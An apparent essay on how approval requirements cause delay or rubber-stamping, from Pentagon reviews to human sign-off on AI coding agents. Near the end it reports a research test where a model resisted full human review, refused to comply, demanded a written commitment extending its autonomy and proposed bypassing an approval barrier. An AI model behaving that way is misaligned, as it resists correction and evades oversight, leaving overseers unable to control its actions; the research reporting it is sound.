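Officers with more freedom paid 9% less on average for goods of the same quality. If the audits had mainly been stopping officers from stealing or overpaying their friends, this group's prices should have risen. Bonuses alone had little effect on average.

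The result depended on how promptly the auditor approved purchases. Some auditors approved them throughout the year, while others left many until the last weeks of the financial year. Giving officers more freedom lowered prices most where the auditor tended to delay. Bonuses worked only where the auditor was prompt, presumably because an officer who cannot get a purchase approved has little control over its price.

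Delay can raise prices because suppliers have to wait for their money. Suppose a shopkeeper pays 2% a month to borrow and expects the government to pay four months late. He has to add 8% to his price to break even, and a rival who can't afford to wait won't bid.

VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, concludes that elaborate checks before payment are probably doing more harm than good in many places. It recommends giving officers more freedom and auditing them rigorously afterwards. It also acknowledges that this freedom might attract dishonest people to the job over time, which a short experiment could not detect. An auditor can look up the market price of paper later, but an officer buying a hospital scanner could hide a much larger overcharge, so an early check may be more useful there.

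The officers and auditors were all public servants, but the officers worked for provincial departments and the auditors for a national accounting service, so an officer's manager could not order an auditor to hurry. The government could still move the power to approve small purchases without compensating the auditors for losing it.

### Fifty-six offices for one document

A major American weapons programme needs a "milestone decision" before it can start full development, and another before it can start production. To get one, the programme has to document up to 49 kinds of information, including its costs, its test plans and how it will prevent corrosion. *Acquisition Reform* (2015) is an audit of this process by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress.

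GAO surveyed 24 programme managers who had recently been through a milestone. On average, they needed more than two years to complete the required documents, and their offices spent 5,600 staff days on them, or more than 20 years of work for one person. That figure excludes reviewers' time, which the programme offices could not know. Each requirement took about a year, split evenly between writing and review.

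The longest reviews went through eight levels of the Pentagon. As many as 56 offices could review an Air Force acquisition strategy, which sets out how a programme will develop and buy a weapon, and some could review it more than once. The levels generally reviewed one after another, so each could raise new questions after the previous one had finished.

The programme managers thought the reviews added high value to 10% of the documents, moderate value to 61% and less to 29%. The managers were the people under review, so they felt the delay and may not have noticed the mistakes that the reviews prevented. But the senior officials responsible for groups of programmes, and the three executives who ran acquisition for the Army, Navy and Air Force, gave similar answers. One of those three and some senior staff in the Secretary of Defense's office did defend the reviews, saying they made sure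 documents were complete before an executive spent time on them.

GAO warns that its survey samples cannot represent all weapons programmes, and they include only programmes that reached a milestone. Engineers can also keep working while other people write and review the documents, so two years of paperwork may delay a programme by less than two years.

GAO compared the ordinary process with two quicker ones:

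| Process | Review before the decision | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary programmes studied in detail | Up to eight levels | About 24 months |
| Some classified programmes | One executive, then a small board | About 2 months |
| Five manufacturers, including Boeing and Honda | One or two levels | A few weeks to a few months |

The board for the classified programmes normally had to agree unanimously, so every member had a veto. It could still decide quickly because it had few members, the programmes had experienced staff, and the most senior official could override the others. A few vetoes therefore need not cause much delay if their holders talk to each other directly.

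The quicker processes also had easier conditions. The companies often made simpler products, and their managers lost money if a product reached the market late. The Pentagon may also allow a short process mainly for teams it already trusts. The Navy's A-12 attack aircraft was a classified programme that few outsiders could examine, yet the Defense Secretary cancelled it in 1991, after the government had spent billions of dollars without receiving any aircraft.

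The Pentagon's first policy on buying weapons, in 1971, was seven pages long. Officials and Congress later added requirements on cost estimates, technology and testing. GAO accepts that each addressed a real weakness, but objects that weapons still came in late and over budget as the reviews accumulated. This record casts doubt on the value of the whole process, but it does not show what would have happened without it.

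### Why the people in charge did not simply overrule the reviewers

Several senior officials tried to shorten the process, with little success. The head of systems engineering asked for short plans with limited, specific information, but one Navy programme's plan grew from 100 pages to 243 as his staff and others asked for additions. A programme to upgrade the F-22 fighter asked for 17 requirements to be waived and received two waivers. A Defense Secretary ordered a simpler process for a new bomber, but the programme gradually lost most of that flexibility. In 2013 the Pentagon's top acquisition official asked each service to nominate a programme for a trial with fewer reviews. More than a year later there were no nominees, and the trial was on hold.

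A superior can overrule any particular reviewer, but doing so takes time, and he can't examine every disagreement. Suppose each of 56 offices raises two objections to a document and their superior needs ten minutes to settle each one. Settling them all would take almost 19 hours. The top acquisition official was responsible for milestone decisions on 38 programmes, so handling one such document from each would take about 18 working weeks.

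Reviewers also had no reason to limit their requests. Officials told GAO that specialist staff focused on their own subjects and were not held accountable for the delay or expense their changes caused. An engineer who asks for another test plan gets a more complete file, while the programme manager has to find the time and money for it. Getting a requirement waived took so much work that programme offices often found it easier to comply. As with other checks, whoever grants the waiver risks being blamed if something later goes wrong.

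Congress went further in November 2015, moving milestone decisions on major programmes from the Defense Secretary's office to the individual services, which removed some levels of review. By 2019 the services held that authority for many programmes, according to a later GAO report. They also adopted a software tool with a 14-day target for reviewers to comment and approve. If eight levels each took the full 14 days once, reviewing a document would take 16 weeks, compared with about six months in the 2015 survey. The trials of a simpler process took longer to arrange. GAO records that each service had chosen a programme by February 2020, five years after the audit, and that the trials were still under way in September 2022.

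### The Pentagon's changes in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, announced a reorganization that replaced the officials overseeing groups of related programmes with "portfolio acquisition executives". According to *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026), each programme manager now reports directly to one of these executives, whom Hegseth called the "single accountable official". The executives can move money and relax a weapon's requirements to deliver it on time. *Pentagon wants calculated risk culture in weapons buying revamp* (Army Times, 2025) describes this as an effort to let them take calculated risks.

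The reorganization also includes a plan to cut documentation to the legal minimum and hand the required reviews to the military services, according to GovWin's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*. Handing over a review removes a level of approval only if the service doesn't add one of its own. The legal minimum depends on Congress, which was revising the acquisition statutes at the same time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon, Congress Push Military Acquisition Changes*.

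The plan also adds new reviews. Holland & Knight (2025) list monthly meetings to check whether programmes are speeding up, along with scorecards that track the time from an agreed need to a working weapon. These could make executives accountable for delay, which the old reviewers were not. The new reviews will also need briefings, and in 2015 programmes already gave an average of 55 before a milestone.

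It is too early to tell whether the reviews have become shorter. The Pentagon gave itself two years to move all major programmes to the new system. *From Reform To Results* (Marino, 2026), an Army article, reports tangible progress from the first 60 days, but the Army is assessing its own reform, and 60 days is a small part of a process that used to take two years. Repeating GAO's count of offices and review times would be a better test.

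### Outside approval for software releases

Many companies require someone outside a software team to approve each change before it reaches customers. The approver may be a senior manager or a committee, often called a change advisory board. DORA, a research group that Google bought in 2018, has surveyed people who work in software about these approvals.

DORA's founders reported their early results in the 2018 book *Accelerate*. Teams that needed outside approval released changes less often and took longer to get each change out and to restore service after a failure. Outside approval did not correlate with the change fail rate, which DORA defines as the share of releases that need immediate repair. *Accelerate* calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

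DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* again links heavy approval processes to slower and less stable releases. In that survey, teams that needed outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the lowest performers. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests that slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier. Suppose a team makes 20 changes a month and each has a 2% chance of causing a fault. If the team releases them one at a time, 2% of its releases fail. If it releases all 20 together, the release has a 33% chance of failing, and if it fails, engineers have to search 20 changes for the cause.

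This arithmetic also makes the finding in *Accelerate* harder to interpret. In the example, batching greatly increases the chance that a release fails, although the expected number of faults is the same. If teams with outside approval released larger batches but their releases failed no more often than other teams', their changes must have been safer on average. The approvals may have been catching faults, or more of these teams may handle money or medical records and therefore write more careful code.

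The surveys can't separate these possibilities because respondents describe their own teams and no one assigned approval processes at random. Instability may also lead to more approvals, since DORA notes that companies often add them after their systems become unstable. A misplaced button and a lost day of bank payments each count as one failure, so a failure rate could fail to reflect the value of a committee that prevents a rare disaster.

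Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, also based on a survey, similarly found that companies with less rigid and less manual approval managed changes more effectively. The survey has limits similar to those of DORA's, and Puppet and CircleCI sell tools for automating this work.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change while the work is fresh, with automated tests to catch common errors and closer attention to risky changes. This still prevents one person from writing and releasing a change alone. DORA also found that teams did better when everyone understood how to get a change approved, even if the process itself stayed the same.

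The 2025 DORA report drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses. Harvey and DeBellis (2025) say in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* that AI amplifies an organization's existing strengths and weaknesses. Harvey (2025) says in *DORA 2025* that AI helps teams produce more but often makes their software less stable. More changes and more faults make checking more valuable, but they also give reviewers of AI-written code more to do.

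### Checks that catch mistakes

A required check can be quick and useful. In British hospitals, pharmacists review doctors' prescriptions and can question a dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. In a 2009 study for the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, Dornan, Ashcroft and colleagues examined 124,260 medication orders in 19 hospital organizations. Pharmacists found errors in about 9% of the orders, and staff corrected nearly all the errors before they reached a patient.

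Fewer than 2% of the errors could have killed someone, but in a sample that large, this could still mean about 200 prescriptions. Some of these errors might have done no harm, and a nurse might have caught others. Even so, the pharmacists' work is much easier to defend than the 56 reviews of an acquisition strategy. A pharmacist knows things about drugs that the doctor may not, so she is likely to notice different mistakes. She can also settle most questions with a phone call.

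### What changes when approvers share an employer

Like a building inspector, a reviewer at the Pentagon can't sell her approval, but the programme manager can add the section she wants or ask their shared superior to step in. Permanent deadlock is less likely than between independent agencies because the superior can settle a dispute once he attends to it.

The power to overrule objections can also remove a check that was working. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

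Inside an organization, an approver's career also depends on how her superiors respond to her decisions. If they punish only accidents, asking for another revision is safer for her than approving, which would explain much of what GAO found. Refusing becomes risky if they punish only delay. Boeing, one of the companies whose quick decisions GAO held up as a model, had employees who approved parts of its aircraft designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. A House committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX after two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to its 2020 report, 39% of the employees who responded to a 2016 company survey of these approvers said they had felt undue pressure. An approver under such pressure may keep work moving by signing things she hasn't properly checked.

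## How human approval of AI agents works in practice

When an AI agent asks for approval, the approver is usually the person who gave it the task. She loses time whenever the work stops, so she has no reason to hold out, unlike an auditor in Punjab, who could leave a file on his desk and lose little. Gridlock should therefore be rarer with AI agents than in the Pentagon. The evidence from coding agents, the most widely used kind, fits that expectation, but it also shows that many people approve requests they have hardly read or turn the requests off.

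### What happens when an agent asks

An agent works in a loop. It plans what to do, acts, and observes the result before planning again (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). A language model does the planning, and a program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions and returns the results to the model.

To request approval, the harness pauses this loop before a proposed action, shows the action to the user and waits. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent what to do instead. If she never answers, the action never happens, so this is a full sign-off requirement. Some requests also offer a button that approves all later actions of the same kind.

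*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the approval rules in six coding tools. Anthropic's Claude Code asks by default before it changes a file in the user's project, while OpenAI's Codex makes such changes without asking. All six can also run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything the user could do on her computer. Most compare each command with a list of patterns to decide whether to ask.

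Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who has to approve every file change and shell command cannot start a large task and walk away. If a task needs 60 approvals and she answers each in ten seconds, she spends ten minutes on approvals. But if she leaves for a two-hour meeting and the next request appears a minute later, the agent does only one minute of work during the meeting.

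The user also may not know what she is approving. A request shows the text of a command, not its effect. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The request showed her a dense line of code that checked for the file, edited it and searched it. One of the options was to stop asking about that type of edit.

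### How often people approve, and what they miss

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are rubber-stamping. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. Anthropic compares the approval rate for commands with how users respond when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, which they reject 39% of the time. People evidently do refuse things when they read them, but the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement, since a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach.

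Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, so a reader who looked for the danger could have seen it.

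Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would produce such a drop, but testers who got through 50 requests in one session may have been clicking quickly from the start. Having no code of their own to lose may also have made testers careless, while knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic was promoting the automatic checker when it published these results, so replication by an outside group would be valuable.

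If one command in a thousand is dangerous and people catch 13.6% of those, then 100,000 approval requests include 100 dangerous commands. Users stop about 14 of them and let about 86 through. They also have to answer 99,900 requests about harmless commands.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why users' attention fades. To judge a request, a user has to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and foresee what the next step could break, while the agent produces text faster than she can read it. The paper also argues that relying on an agent weakens the skills needed to check it, so a programmer who no longer writes code gets worse at spotting bad code. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people using chatbots, so the long-term effect on people who supervise agents is still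 uncertain.

### Turning the requests off

Many users turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests turned off, a setting users call "YOLO mode".

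Users turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, where a turn is the work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

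Anthropic's interpretation is that new users oversee the agent by approving each step, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the same figures under a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". This sceptical reading seems fairer, because automatic approval rose by 20 percentage points and interruptions by four, and many interruptions have little to do with safety. In about a third of interruptions, the user was supplying technical details or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the change may also occur because people who distrust the agent are less likely to keep using it for 750 sessions.

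Interrupting an agent works only if the action can still be stopped or undone. Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A Claude model made these classifications, which do not account for checks that took place outside the data.

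Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Among the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that specified whether the user could recover, 40% described a permanent loss.

The user's review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do; some cases involved both. One user turned off a protection against deleting files so that an agent could remove duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. But the model contributed to 168 cases and weaknesses in the harness to 218, so better review would have prevented only some of the damage.

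These counts do not show how much riskier automatic approval is. The 80 cases are 28% of the total, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with approval requests turned off. If a quarter of all sessions ran without requests and caused a quarter of the accidents, they would be no riskier than the others. But the two figures cover different tools and periods, so comparing them can't establish the relative risk. People also post about disasters far more readily than about accidents that a request prevented.

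### A company that doubled its output of code

Programmers also review each other's work. One programmer submits a change as a "pull request", a colleague examines it, comments on it and approves it, and someone then merges it into the shared code. The colleague is closer to an official approver, because she did not ask for the change and has her own work to do.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their merged changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Only part of the increase came from AI. The study's preferred estimate, which removes company-wide trends, is that adopting and using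 the tools multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

The company also had more developers submitting changes, so the total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many changes per reviewer. In the simple queue model, a reviewer with little time to spare would fall further behind every day if her requests doubled. At this company the work kept moving, because people examined less of it. Applying the percentages in the study to the growth in volume gives these rough counts:

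| What a human reviewer did | For every 100 changes before | For the 310 changes that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Almost all the extra reviewing consisted of approvals without comment, which roughly doubled per reviewer. Some of those reviewers may have read the code and found nothing to say. The share of changes covered by automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

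Changes that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments. He and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewing time, though the AI-written changes may also have been harder in ways that their size does not reflect. The 20% is probably an underestimate, because the company began approving some changes automatically late in the study, which shortened the wait.

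The usual measures of quality hardly moved. The share of changes that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The old reviews may have caught few serious faults, automated review may have caught them instead, or the faults may not have appeared yet. He and colleagues find no sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out a slower one, because many defects never lead to a reversal and the reversal rate does not measure whether anyone still understands the code.

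Other evidence suggests that this company's thin reviewing is not unusual. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged changes made by a person with AI help had received no review or comment from anyone else. Changes from people with little stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, though a careful project would want the opposite.

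*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. AI-written changes were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so a few very productive people may account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on every kind of change, including those with no detectable AI use, which suggests overloaded reviewers more than special trust in AI.

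In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of 239 respondents said that more changes have needed review since AI-written changes became common in their projects.

Automated reviewers do not necessarily reduce the human review workload. After open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more changes, with about 14% more comments on each, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid, which is itself a kind of review. The same study found no sign that AI review solves the problem of review volume, though overloaded teams may be the most likely to try it.

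### Telling real review from nominal review

An approval requirement can therefore lead to waiting, rubber-stamping or bypass, in which the action never reaches a person. A company's records can help to distinguish them:

| | Time to an answer | Refusals and edits | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real review | Longer for large or risky requests | Some, mostly on the worse proposals | Reviewers catch planted errors |
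| Waiting | Long, mostly before anyone opens the request | Any level | Unanswered requests pile up |
| Rubber-stamping | Very short, whatever the request | Close to none | Planted errors get through |
| Bypass | None recorded | None recorded | Far more actions than requests |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks use such measures to classify their agents. Under its draft scheme, a bank may say that a person approves each of an agent's important actions only if the log shows people taking time, sometimes editing proposals and sometimes rejecting them. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the bank must classify the agent as one that handles the whole task itself and asks for help when unsure, regardless of the agent's settings.

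Each measure can mislead when used alone. If a reviewer approves nine requests in two seconds each and spends ten minutes on the tenth, her average is about a minute, which looks reasonable. At the company that doubled its output, reviews of AI-written changes were slower, but the number of silent approvals also grew. It is better to look at the whole spread of times, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, and to separate the time a request sits unopened from the time someone spends reading it.

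A low refusal rate may only mean that the agent proposes sensible things. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, the refusal rates of a reviewer who catches every dangerous request and one who catches none differ by a tenth of a percentage point. That difference is too small to detect in ordinary records, because people also refuse requests for many other reasons. Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend occasionally planting wrong but harmless proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as Anthropic's vendor did with its testers.

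Bypass is easy to overlook because approval records omit the actions that skip review. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, the user's rules let 900 of them run without a request, and she approves 97 of the other 100. Her approval rate is 97%, but she has reviewed only a tenth of the actions. To measure how much its people supervise, a company should divide the number of reviewed actions by the number of all actions, not by the number of requests.

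The two approval rates that Anthropic has published rose from 93% to 97%. The rate should fall as users write rules for routine commands, because the remaining requests should be more doubtful. The rise is only weak evidence that users gave those requests no extra attention, since the two rates may cover different users and product versions, and the agent may have improved.

### One approver, and usually a programmer

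Most of these figures describe people writing software, who can often undo a mistake by restoring a saved copy and have automatic tests to catch some of the rest. A clerk who approves payments can't rely on either safeguard. That might make him more careful, but he might also approve requests just as quickly after seeing fifty harmless ones in a morning.

Much of the evidence also comes from companies studying their own products or staff. At Anthropic, for example, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Engineers at an AI company know the tool unusually well, so other workplaces may not see the same improvement.

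None of these studies follows one request through several required approvers. Five people who each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about half of them. If each also refused 3% of harmless commands, together they would stop about one in seven. Both figures would be lower if later approvers could see that a colleague had already approved the command and relied on that approval.

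## Would required human approvals bring an AI-run organization to a standstill?

The argument that they would has four premises:

1. Required approvals will multiply, especially after incidents.
2. Agents will make more requests than people can review.
3. Approvers will take the blame for accidents but bear none of the cost of delay.
4. Nobody will be able to override an approver, bundle requests together or bypass the process.

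If all four conditions are true, work more or less stops. If only the fourth is false, work probably continues with less checking than the rules require. Few organizations leave most of their work to AI agents yet, so the evidence comes mainly from coding teams, government offices and calculations.

### Will the approvals multiply?

After an agent deletes a customer database, the obvious response is to require somebody to approve every deletion. That requirement would be as hard to drop as the Pentagon's reviews were, even in an organization run by agents.

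Businesses also have a strong incentive to limit approvals, because they want the agents they pay for to be working. Many users of coding agents have already switched off some or all approval requests. After an accident, a small software firm may well add an automatic test instead of a human sign-off. The first premise therefore looks sound for banks, hospitals and government departments, where an inspector may later ask who approved what, but doubtful for a start-up with ten employees.

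### A thousand agents and ten approvers

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each ask for approval twice a day, for a total of 2,000 daily requests. Ten people review them, and each can sign off on 100 in an eight-hour day, or about one every five minutes.

| Rule | Sign-offs needed each day | Requests people can decide each day | Requests left over each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign-off for every request | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
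| Three sign-offs for every request | 6,000 | 333 | 1,667 |
| Three sign-offs for 5% of requests, none for the rest | 300 | 333, but only 100 arrive | 0 |

After 20 working days under the first rule, 20,000 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 20 days. Under the second rule, a new request waits about 100 days. The third rule takes less than a third of the reviewers' time, provided the right 5% of requests reach them.

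In practice the backlog might stop growing, because an agent waiting for one approval often can't get far enough to need another. If every agent stops work until its request is answered, no more than 1,000 requests are ever waiting. The company then works at the pace of its reviewers, which is half of full speed with one required sign-off and a sixth with three. That would be a severe loss but not a standstill. The backlog grows without limit only if agents start other tasks while they wait and keep submitting requests.

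The reviewers could also read faster. To keep up with 2,000 requests a day, they would have to complete each sign-off in less than two and a half minutes under the first rule and in 48 seconds under the second. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who weighs the faults she might miss against how long her reading keeps others waiting. She doesn't check drafts below a certain level of risk, and as the queue gets more congested, she raises that level and spends less time on the rest. For example, if each minute of reading halves the chance of missing a fault, doubling the harm from waiting takes one minute off every review and eliminates those that would have lasted less than a minute. A conscientious reviewer can therefore gradually start rubber-stamping requests without ever deciding to.

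Alternatively, the company could hire more reviewers. It would need 20 for one sign-off per request and 60 for three. If a reviewer costs $400 a day, each sign-off costs $4 and three cost $12, which is trivial for a $50,000 purchase but excessive for a one-line change to a draft.

Hiring also has to keep up with the agents, which are much easier to add than people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, proves that if reviewers have K hours a day and the requests need W hours, people can properly review at most K/W of the requests without building up a backlog. When W grows at a steady rate and K stays the same, that share falls towards zero. If requests at the example company doubled every year, its ten reviewers could read half of them in the first year, a quarter in the second and less than 2% in the sixth.

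The second premise is therefore the strongest of the four, but it supports the conclusion that people can't review everything, not that work will stop.

### Who bears the cost of a delay?

The third premise is mostly false today, because the person who approves an agent's action is usually the one who wants the result. Mitchell and colleagues regard this as a weakness, since someone who benefits from an action has a reason not to stop it. They recommend "role separation", which means that someone who does not benefit from the action decides whether to approve it.

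That would remove the temptation to approve, but it would also make the approver much like the building inspector, who loses nothing when work is delayed. A sensible safeguard could therefore make the third premise true. Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and to reward careful oversight. These changes suit their concern about careless approval. But if a reviewer's bonus depends only on the bad actions she stops, she has an incentive to stop anything doubtful.

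A company could counter this by checking for both kinds of error. It could plant faulty proposals to see whether she catches them, and have someone else review a sample of the requests she refused or delayed to see how many were harmless. The second check is less common, perhaps because refusing a harmless request leaves no accident to investigate.

### Can anyone get round an approver?

Inside one company the fourth premise is weak, because a shared superior can overrule an approver or abolish the sign-off. It also helps to group requests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. If the example company grouped its 2,000 requests into 200 batches of ten, and each batch took four times as long to review as a single request, the reviews would take as much time as 800 single sign-offs, which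 ten people could handle. But the agent must be able to hold or undo all ten actions until someone reviews them. It can do that with edits to a file but not with emails to customers.

The premise is more plausible when agents from several organizations work together. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from "federated" ones, in which several organizations share a set of rules and none can control the whole. Suppose a manufacturer's agent orders parts from a supplier's agent and pays through a bank's agent, and each firm requires a human sign-off. No chief executive is in charge of all three firms, but the manufacturer can switch to another supplier or bank if one is too slow. The arrangement becomes an anticommons only when each party is hard to replace, as the only owner of a necessary data set would be.

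A chief executive also cannot waive a sign-off that the law requires. If only two officials at a regulator can approve a type of action that agents at 500 companies want to take, the companies can do little except wait or lobby.

### Why keep some decisions for people?

Some sign-offs exist because a wrong action would be worse than a slow one. The EU AI Act requires one for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a station camera to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for this kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU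 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

If each officer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, two who err independently confirm only 1%, and the second check might take a minute.

A more ambitious argument for required approvals is that they could help prevent a seizure of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to take over a country has so far needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace them. An AI agent trained to obey one leader might carry out an unlawful order that a soldier could refuse. They want to prevent any small group from controlling the most capable systems without oversight. One way to do that is to require several people to approve the most dangerous uses, and the American military already applies a two-person rule to nuclear weapons.

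In an AI-run organization, human approvals are required because multiple vetoes tend to prevent action. Suppose five people must approve an action, and each would agree to an illegitimate order 10% of the time and a legitimate one 95% of the time. If they decide independently, all five agree to an illegitimate order once in 100,000 times, but they also block almost a quarter of the legitimate ones. That trade-off may be good for deploying weapons but terrible for ordering parts. Five people who owe their careers to the same leader, however, may provide little more protection than one.

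The argument against requiring approvals everywhere is that they cost too much or become a formality. An AI made the argument about cost in a test reported in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026). The researchers trained language models on different written principles. Some described a "virtuous" agent with a strong sense of its own worth, and others described an agent subordinate to humans. In one scenario, a model trained on the "virtuous" principles worked for a fictional law firm, deciding which documents were privileged and so exempt from disclosure to the other side. Human lawyers checked about 2% of its decisions.

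A second model, playing a junior partner, suggested that a person should approve every decision, then asked the agent to argue against the idea. The agent replied that full review would not meaningfully improve accuracy and "would cripple throughput". When the partner said the policy might take effect anyway, the agent refused to comply as asked and demanded a written commitment to extend its autonomy. When asked about a technical barrier that would hold every document until a human clicked to approve it, the agent said it would flag urgent documents to bypass the barrier.

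The reply is weak evidence about throughput, because the model's instructions already included the claim that reviewing every document "does not scale", and the partner had asked for the argument. The arithmetic is still right. One of the firm's cases had 412,000 documents, and ten lawyers working 40 hours a week would need 17 weeks to review them at a minute each. The claim about accuracy is less convincing. The lawyers agreed with the agent on about 99.1% of the decisions they checked, but at that rate they would dispute about 3,700 decisions in this case, and a privileged document can be hard to get back once the other side has it.

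This was one example conversation with a model trained for the experiment, so it does not show how commercial agents behave. Across the wider tests, though, the virtuous models resisted losing autonomy or other powers more than the subordinate models, which were more willing to help with harmful requests. Training agents to accept every human decision might therefore make approvals easier to impose but also make the agents more useful to someone who wants to seize power.

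### Cheaper bargaining

AI might also make consent easier to collect. An agent can fill in forms, find the rules that apply and draft answers to an approver's likely questions. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, predicts that agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs in digital markets. Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, sets out the most detailed hopes for bargaining over consent in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity. He imagines everyone having an agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. A lorry's agent could pay a street's residents for the fumes or choose another route, and a developer's agent could find the price at which every neighbour would accept a building.

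Krier recognises that one neighbour could hold out. To prevent this, he proposes a bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept, and software combines the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that nobody gains by exaggerating because everyone receives the same price.

Offering every owner the same price doesn't quite work if everyone must agree. Suppose 99 homeowners would accept £10,000 each and one needs £50,000. The developer must then offer everyone £50,000, paying £5 million to compensate for losses of just over £1 million. If the building would earn her £3 million, the deal fails although everyone could have gained. The owner with the highest figure also sets the price, so he has a reason to exaggerate. Paying each owner a different amount would be cheaper but would tempt all of them to inflate their figures. Mailath and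 Postlewaite proved that this difficulty is unavoidable in large groups, and faster negotiation does not remove it.

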